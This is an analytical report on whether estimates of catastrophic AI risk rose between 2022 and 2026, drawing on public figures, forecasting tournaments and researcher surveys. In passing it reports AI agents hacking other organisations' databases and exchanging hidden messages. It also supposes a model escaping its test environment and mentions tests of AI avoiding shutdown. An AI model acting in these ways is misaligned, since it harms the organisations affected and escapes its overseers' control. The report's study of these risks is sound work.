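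Amodei's warnings became more urgent. In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. But the essay has no new estimate, and the blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a caveat in which Amodei says he does not intend "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Amodei also said that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the exponential rate of development a warning sign and said, "We need to slow down." He has put the danger at 10 percent or more since 2023, so his call to slow down doesn't imply that his estimate rose.

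### Aaronson and Christiano

In an autumn 2026 interview about AI solving old mathematical problems, Aaronson gave a P(doom) of 5 to 50 percent. He said that the answer depended on the definition of doom, and he was counting "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. His 2 percent on Alexander's list of March 2023 covered only extinction driven by the generative AI race. Most of what looks like the largest increase of all could therefore come from the broader definition, since he already thought the broader risk was much greater in 2023.

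The bottom of the range, 5 percent, is harder to dismiss as evidence of an increase. If it is now his figure for extinction caused mainly by AI, his estimate has more than doubled. But the figure may refer to a different event, and the topic of an interview is not enough to infer why he changed an estimate.

Christiano has given no new estimate, but he has given a reason for greater concern. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". Constantin (2026) writes in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that recent progress led him to this view. He also mentioned very rapid progress over the past year when the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment to its board. He is therefore one of the few people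 with a detailed estimate from 2023 who later said that new capabilities had made them more worried.

But Christiano was describing near-term risk, which can rise steeply while an estimate with no deadline stays the same. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that in 2023 he saw a 5 percent chance that AI able to take over would exist within three years, and that he now sees a 40 percent chance. If the 22 percent he gave for takeover in his 2023 breakdown applies whenever such AI arrives, his estimate of takeover risk within three years has risen from about 1 percent to about 9 percent, while his estimate with no deadline is still 22 percent. His warning is good evidence that new technology raised his estimate of risk for the next few years, but weak evidence about his overall P(doom).

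Readers disagreed about whether he sounded more worried. In the comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one reader complained that he had softened his writing even further. Another found the statement starker than his earlier writing, and suggested that he might have been writing more cautiously because of the board seat but also more bluntly because the danger was closer.

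### Other pairs of figures

Several other well-known people have given figures at different times, and the large increase among them came too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | About 20% (2021) | Over 80% (December 2023) | Large rise, before reasoning models |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% (June 2024) | 70–80% (April 2025) | Old figure repeated as the bottom of a range |
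| William MacAskill | 3% (2022) | 1–10% (2025) | Old figure inside the new range |
| Peter Wildeford | About 25% (by 2023) | 20–30% (2025) | None |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% (reported in September 2025) | About 20% (reported in September 2026) | None |

Hendrycks went from odds of 1:4 to more than 4:1, at least a sixteenfold increase. No increase after o1 was comparable. Kokotajlo's range might include a small rise, but a shorter timeline can't have caused it, because he had recently moved his expected date for AGI from 2027 to 2028. Axios may have been reporting the same old remark by Musk in both years.

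Other people gave high figures in 2025, including 90 percent or more from the physicist Max Tegmark and 70 percent from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave 12 percent that August. A figure from 2025 doesn't by itself show whether a person's estimate rose or fell, since they might have given much the same figure in 2023. Dates can also mislead, as with the 5 to 50 percent from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, which circulates with a date of May 2025 but comes from a 2011 interview.

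Some people kept roughly the same estimates after considering the new technology. The founder of the software project 15.ai wrote in September 2026 that an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was "awesome", but that their P(doom) of under 1 percent had not changed much. The livestreamer known as Destiny raised his estimate to 5 percent during a debate in February 2026, presumably because of the arguments rather than any new technology.

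### One estimate taken apart

The forum author published no estimate in 2023, so this case cannot count as a second rise in the sense used here. It is still useful because anyone can recalculate the estimate, while most people announce a new number without showing how they reached it.

In June 2025 the author debated Liron Shapira, who runs a show about AI risk, live. Shapira has a list of eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, which he calls the "Doom Train". Anyone who doesn't believe in doom has to accept at least one of them. The author gave each claim a probability and multiplied along the branches of a flowchart, much as Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six steps. Five of the claims mattered most to what did and didn't change a year later.

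| Claim | Probability in 2025 | View in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% | Less plausible after a year of better agents and mathematical breakthroughs |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | Less plausible, because AIs did things that they admitted were wrong |
| People will catch and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30%, because companies and officials had reacted to incidents |
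| The most powerful AI will not try to take over | 50% | No substantial change |
| Researchers can align superintelligence | 20% | No substantial change |

The result in 2025 was an "inside view" of 30.63 percent, an estimate based on the author's own reasoning before allowing for other people's opinions. The author thought this was too high and multiplied it by three discount factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters saw little danger, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem afraid.

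30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%

The author later revised the inside view for 2025 to 37.5 percent, which brings the final figure to 3.38 percent.

Together the discounts multiply any estimate by 0.09. One reader noticed that the answer could never exceed 9 percent, even if the author became certain of every step towards doom. The author called the discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, not the probability. Converting 37.5 percent to odds of 3:5 and then applying the discounts gives odds of 0.054:1, or about 5.1 percent instead of 3.38 percent.

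By August 2026 the inside view had risen from 37.5 to 42.22 percent. Agents had affected it in both directions. They had hacked into other organisations' databases and exchanged hidden messages, which weakened the author's hope that cleverer systems would be morally better. But the danger now seemed to be emerging gradually, with accidents frightening enough to get a response, which raised the chance of catching a misaligned AGI in time. A shorter timeline could contribute little, since the author had already given AGI by 2040 an 85 percent chance. If the 37.5 percent figure rested on that estimate, certainty that AGI would arrive by 2040 would have raised it only to about 44 percent.

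The author then abandoned two of the discounts. He or she now thought the comparison with failed prophecies was unfair, because leading scientists warning about their own field are not much like religious zealots, and no one would be alive to remember an earlier extinction. Developers and officials could also overlook a danger or feel trapped in a race, and by 2026 many of them were speaking out. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the American government to help pace progress.

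Superforecasters kept a large influence, but the author now averaged their view with the inside view instead of using it as a discount. Their median estimate was 0.88 percent for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. With a weight of 60 percent on that figure, the new total is

(0.6 × 0.88%) + (0.4 × 42.22%) = 17.42%

Changing one thing at a time shows where the increase came from.

| Change | Estimate afterwards | Points added |
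|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with an inside view of 37.5% | 3.38% | |
| Inside view rises to 42.22% | 3.80% | 0.4 |
| Discounts for past prophecies and for insiders removed | 8.44% | 4.6 |
| Superforecasters averaged in at 80%, instead of a discount of 0.2 | 9.15% | 0.7 |
| Their weight cut from 80% to 60% | 17.42% | 8.3 |

If the new inside view is applied last, it adds 1.9 points instead of 0.4, still less than a seventh of the 14-point increase. The author likewise concluded that new evidence explained a modest part of the increase and that the new method explained most of it. More than half of the increase came from reducing one weight from 80 to 60 percent, a choice the author called largely arbitrary. A weight of 40 percent would have given a P(doom) of about 26 percent.

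Progress in AI did contribute to the change in method, however. The author trusted superforecasters less partly because they had given only a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Progress in AI can therefore raise a person's P(doom) by discrediting the forecasters who had kept it low, even if AI itself seems no more dangerous. The author did not estimate how much of the reduction in the superforecasters' weight was due to this forecast.

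The two totals also differ in the periods and outcomes they cover. The figure for 2025 was for doom by 2040, while the superforecasters' estimate in the new total runs to 2050 and includes disasters that most people would survive.

### Alarm inside the companies

Staff at AI companies were reported to be worried well before the arguments of late 2026. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. That August, *The Atlantic* reported growing pessimism among people worried about AI. In 2026 the warnings came from more senior people. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* on 8 September that OpenAI's chief scientist had described growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down.

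Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public the same week. Sceptics suspected the company of advertising the power of its product, but Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. According to Constantin, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This might mean that people worry more as they learn more, or equally that Anthropic's earliest employees joined because they were already worried. Marks was comparing colleagues with one another, so his remark doesn't show whether any of them had become more concerned since 2023.

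It is unclear whether Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate of more than 10 percent was an increase, because there is no earlier ten-year estimate from him to compare it with. The figure was his personal view, and Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Hubinger's employer, had given a range of 0 to 10 percent in July 2025. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but are not, but gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although ten years from his post is 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10 percent total would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

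In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. That is a serious judgment by people who have seen the models, but it is not an estimate of P(doom). A model can be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals hack hospitals, even if it could never take control of the world. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. An employee could agree with that judgment and still oppose releasing the newest model.

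Some people came to feel the risk more strongly without necessarily raising their estimates. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes one such change. Its author, who works for an organisation focused on AI safety, had taken the subject seriously without really believing that anything extreme was likely to happen, but had now lost that disbelief. The author admits to forming opinions largely by instinct, and might have given an estimate of 10 percent both before and after.

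How much an incident should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely the incident is in worlds that end in catastrophe than in worlds that don't. Suppose an employee whose P(doom) is 20 percent, or odds of 1:4, sees a model escape from its test environment. If such escapes are twice as likely in the worlds that end in catastrophe, the odds become 1:2 and the estimate rises to 33 percent. But escapes may be almost as common in worlds where companies notice the problem and fix it. If they are only 1.2 times as likely in worlds that end in catastrophe, the estimate rises to 23 percent.

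## Forecasting panels from 2022 to 2026

Members of a forecasting panel all answer the same question about the same event and deadline, so a second rise in risk estimates should be easier to detect there than in interviews. However, the 2022 and 2026 panels had different members, so their results cannot be used to compare the same people's estimates before and after the first reasoning model. The experts on the 2026 panel also estimated the risk at different speeds of progress, which the interviews did not cover. They thought a catastrophe about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress.

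### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on AI and other dangers, and 80 superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasting records. They worked in teams through four stages, writing down the reasons for their forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

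The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so on questions that ran beyond 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments.

Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.13 percent chance and the median AI expert 12 percent. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe on this scale. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so many of these catastrophes would not be existential. The definition also excluded cases in which an AI took permanent control without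 killing many people. For extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in the remotest places.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants with better reciprocal scores tended to see less risk. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. Nobody has shown that predicting one's colleagues and predicting the distant future are the same skill, so the scores are not yet a good reason to trust the lower figure. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they belong to a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing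 forecasts together.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument between the specialists and the generalists did not materially change either side's views. One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements. Other participants remembered many careless answers, including higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050.

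Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute published the results the following July, during the public argument about extinction, but the forecasts were not a reaction to the new chatbots. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22 percent during the tournament, wrote after the results came out that the figure would now probably be in the 30s. This rise between 2022 and 2023 suggests that some of the tournament's figures were out of date when they were published.

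### Experts in 2022 and experts in 2026

In the summer of 2025 the institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that surveying the same people repeatedly may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

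The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included almost the same catastrophe question as XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians without either assumption.

| Forecasters | Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
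|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Expert estimates appear to have fallen sharply, from 12 percent in 2022 to 5 percent in 2026, as reasoning models and agents arrived. The 2026 estimate of 10 percent is conditional on rapid progress, while the 12 percent estimate is not conditional on any speed of progress, so comparing those two would make the change look much smaller.

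The lower median is not good evidence that experts' estimates fell, because the panels were made up of different experts. About 42 percent of the XPT experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI was common long before ChatGPT. A change in membership can move a median a long way. Suppose that 60 of a panel's 100 members say 12 percent and 40 say 2 percent. The median is 12 percent. If the organisers replace 20 of the members who say 12 percent with people who say 2 percent, the median drops to 2 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

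Estimates of very unlikely events also depend heavily on wording. When the XPT project asked the public about existential risk, the median answer went from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million depending on how the organisers worded the question. Experts' answers presumably vary less with wording, but the XPT participants argued over their figures for months and saw a list of earlier estimates, most at or near 5 percent, which may have pulled their answers towards that figure.

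The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster medians for an AI catastrophe. The forum author whose estimate rose to 17 percent in August 2026 used 0.88 percent as the superforecasters' figure for 2050. That is slightly above the 0.73 percent from 2022, but a difference of 0.15 percentage points between two groups of people is too small to count as a rise.

In the ninth wave, superforecasters gave a median chance of 70 percent that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters and experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A forecaster can therefore think that AI will probably do serious harm and still think it very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

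The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models, one of which matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. On 10 September, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. These figures are close to those of the AI experts of 2022, but the models' individual forecasts varied widely, with Opus 5 at 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5 percent for 2050. The models may also have learned from published human estimates, so their agreement with the experts of 2022 isn't independent confirmation.

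When it announced the models' forecasts, the institute contrasted the LEAP experts' 2 percent by 2050 with Dario Amodei's 25 percent, which it described as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei's answer covered more than extinction and had no deadline. He and the panel probably do disagree, but part of the gap exists because they answered different questions.

### How much faster progress adds

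In the ninth wave's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median risk estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The ratio is larger for 2030 because nobody has built very powerful AI by then in the slow scenario.

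The fivefold difference by 2100 is more surprising, because a slow start leaves seventy years for AI to catch up. In the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that chance is still 60 percent after a slow start, a 2 percent risk by 2100 implies a risk of a little over 3 percent if AGI arrives. If we treat the rapid scenario as AGI by 2030, the corresponding risk is 10 percent. So the experts seem to think AGI is about a third as dangerous if it comes late. Lifland's 2022 figures were only a quarter lower for AGI after 2060 than for AGI in the late 2020s.

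Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

These medians allow a rough estimate of what a shorter timeline should do to the panel's own risk figure. If an expert moves 20 points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress, the risk by 2100 rises by

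20% × (10% − 2%) = 1.6 percentage points

The estimated risk rises by a little under 0.2 percentage points by 2030 and by 0.8 points by 2050. This calculation is rough because medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do, and a worried minority could make the average estimate much higher than the median. Still, adding 1.6 points to the experts' 5 percent would raise it by about a third. If they became certain of rapid progress, their estimate would rise only to 10 percent.

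The median expert attributed about 30 percent of global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow-progress scenario and about 67 percent in the rapid-progress one. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without any AI involvement is hard to imagine. Others thought the non-AI dangers were substantial by themselves.

The AI models also gave higher risk estimates when they assumed greater capabilities, though over a much shorter period. Each model forecast the best AI system's score on a capabilities index six months later. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

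An older result from the 2022 tournament is much weaker evidence for the same link than it seems. In a survey after XPT, 78 superforecasters gave a median 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction caused by AI, without that condition, had been 0.225 percent. Among the AI experts who answered, the median went from 2 to 6 percent. Hadshar describes the superforecasters' estimate as more than quadrupling, but notes that the two questions defined extinction differently. The later one asked about human extinction and did not specify that AI had to cause it.

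That omission could account for most of the increase. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts in all fields. The survey produced the same medians when it asked people to assume AGI by 2070. Many people who had just read about AGI probably had AI in mind when they answered, but the data don't distinguish them from those who included nuclear war and disease. The LEAP question is a better test because it specifies AI as the cause in both scenarios.

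### The dispute over the scenario question

The institute's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, gave a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress, based on LEAP's first wave. A reader objected that the experts had not given those probabilities. They had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

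The reader's first complaint was that "best match" is weaker than "will happen". AI might fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to the moderate one, so panellists would choose "rapid" even though much of the description was false. The institute corrected this in its report and announcement.

A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will end up exactly between the slow and moderate scenarios might predict that half the panel will choose each. That would look like a 50 percent chance of slow progress, although the expert isn't uncertain about AI. Someone who does see a 50 percent chance of slow progress, and expects everybody to recognise it if it happens, would also answer 50. The published averages mix both kinds of answer.

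The reader also thought that the slow scenario already described AI close to AGI, which left no option for people who expected much less. If the ninth wave used the same description, its fivefold difference is between two scenarios with fairly advanced AI, and the difference between rapid progress and real stagnation could be larger.

The dispute doesn't affect the ninth wave's conditional medians, because the experts took each scenario as given. But averaging those medians into a total would require weights, and 23 and 28 percent are unreliable ones. The estimate of 1.6 points avoids this problem because it assumes a shift of 20 points, regardless of the experts' starting estimates.

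### Nine months later, with the same people

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, contains the best-matched comparison in LEAP, but it concerns AI's importance, not its danger. The institute again asked panellists to predict AI's impact by 2040, a question they had answered in the summer of 2025. They used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans.

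The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the public and from the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

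About 74 percent of people stayed within one level of their old answer. Of the rest, 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

This is good evidence that forecasters came to expect more of AI while agents were improving. It can't show the effect of the first reasoning models, which had been public for most of a year when the panel began. Nor does it show that anybody became more afraid, because a technology can be as important as agriculture and do mostly good. In the same wave, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.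 Only 42 percent of the public did, although the public expected AI to matter less.

The panel's dates for AGI are much later than those of the *AI 2027* team. In the eighth wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

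Those dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups thought 80 percent likely. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that they won't moves the experts' even-odds date to about 2057. The institute did not compare these dates with earlier ones from the same people, so the wave doesn't show how far their timelines had shortened.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts soon looked too slow. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, coding tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, twice the record when the survey began.

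### Why better AI might leave the disagreement in place

In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts. Both groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The institute published the results in March 2024.

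Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, which the organisers defined as either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after GPT-4, rather than to arguments.

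The groups then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI system could act autonomously in certain dangerous ways, such as avoiding being switched off. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

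An average can hide a large change in someone's estimate after an unlikely outcome. The organisers described a concerned person with a risk estimate of 25 percent who sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it does not, which the person considers 80 percent likely, the estimate rises by less than five points, to 29.7 percent.

Sceptics and concerned participants disagreed mostly about questions that no test before 2030 could settle. They differed on how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Behind these differences, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent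 species has often driven others extinct, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out.

All this came before the first reasoning model, but it suggests why o1 and its successors might have changed few estimates. The participants expected most of their disagreement to remain, whatever they learned by 2030. They may have misjudged how they would react to AI as capable as that of 2026, and 22 people are a small sample.

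A much shorter timeline might affect the sceptics most. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30 percent, not far from the concerned group's 40 percent. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the 30 percent cannot be compared directly with the 0.12 percent. But the sceptics seem less worried about this century partly because they expect the most powerful AI to arrive after it. If they came to expect it by 2040, their estimate for 2100 could be several times higher.

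### How accurate the forecasters of 2022 were

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

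| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Progress continued to exceed expectations afterwards. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and again found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months generally took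 between six and 18 months.

Forecasters who expected slower progress than this, and who believe that faster progress is more dangerous, have a reason to raise their risk estimates. The increase should be largest for those whose estimates were low because they doubted AI would advance quickly.

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the check doesn't show that the more worried experts were also the better forecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

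Among individual participants, the correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and belief in existential risk was close to zero. Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which may help to explain the weak correlation. The short-term questions therefore did little to distinguish them from skeptics, even when the answers surprised nearly everyone.

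## Surveys of AI researchers and of AI safety leaders

AI researchers as a group did not raise their risk estimates even in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed. In a large survey after ChatGPT's release, researchers expected AI to outperform people at everything 13 years earlier than in a large survey before it, but their median risk estimate stayed at 5 percent. No comparable survey conducted since the first reasoning model seems to have been published. AI safety leaders give much higher estimates, and in 2026 those who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates than the others.

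### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work.

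| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds that machines can outperform people at every task | By 2060 | By 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can take over every occupation | By 2164 | By 2116 |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who put an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |

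The dates depend heavily on how the question is framed. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the top two rows should show nearly the same year, but they are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations and suggests quoting a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Even for tasks alone, the date for a 50 percent chance was around 2040 among people who named a year for a given probability and around 2057 among people who named a probability for a given year.

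The shift towards earlier dates is more reliable than the dates. Even the later of those two forecasts gave an earlier date than the combined forecast of 2022. AI Impacts had invited authors from six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the others.

The median risk estimate stayed at 5 percent, the same as in a 2016 survey, but other measures fell. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, just short of the majority that would have raised the median to at least 10 percent. A year later only 38 percent did, and the mean had dropped by five points. By these measures, researchers became less worried during the year of GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction.

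Part of the fall may come from who finished the survey. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered this question, compared with 3 percent in 2023. If those people were the least worried, the 2022 mean is too high. But even if all of them had answered zero, the mean would have been 14% × 559/738, or 10.6 percent, still above the 2023 mean of 9 percent. Respondents also gave a lower average probability to extremely good outcomes in 2023, so they seem to have moved towards the middle rather than simply become more hopeful.

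### A question that takes the AI for granted

For the question about outcomes, respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are therefore conditional risks with no deadline, so a shorter timeline would not automatically raise them.

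Even if researchers thought AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier, the change in their risk estimates might be too small to see. In Lifland's 2022 forecast, the conditional risk rose by a little under 1 percent of its value for each year that AGI came earlier. If AI researchers' estimates rose at the same rate, moving the date forward by 13 years would raise a 5 percent risk to about 5.5 percent, which most people would still write as 5.

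Researchers' views of what would happen after the machines arrived had not changed either. In both surveys, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years, and a 60 percent chance within thirty. People who expect the same events in the same order, only earlier, have little reason to change their estimate of a conditional risk, so the steady 5 percent doesn't show that researchers failed to think through their new dates.

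### Four wordings, four answers

AI Impacts also asked respondents one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, without telling them to assume anything about future AI. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the exact wordings, medians and means. The table includes the question about outcomes for comparison.

| Event in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
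|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the second includes the first, but it received the higher median and mean. Perhaps a named cause is easier to imagine. Extinction is also only one kind of extremely bad outcome, yet respondents gave it a mean of 16.2 percent when asked about it separately, and gave all extremely bad outcomes 9 percent when dividing 100 points among five boxes. The highest mean in the table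 is more than ten points above the lowest, which is twice the change between 2022 and 2023.

A shorter timeline should most directly affect the 100-year version, because it is the only one with a deadline. AI Impacts introduced it in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The medians for the other two extinction questions were 5 and 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023, though only about 150 people answered each question in 2022.

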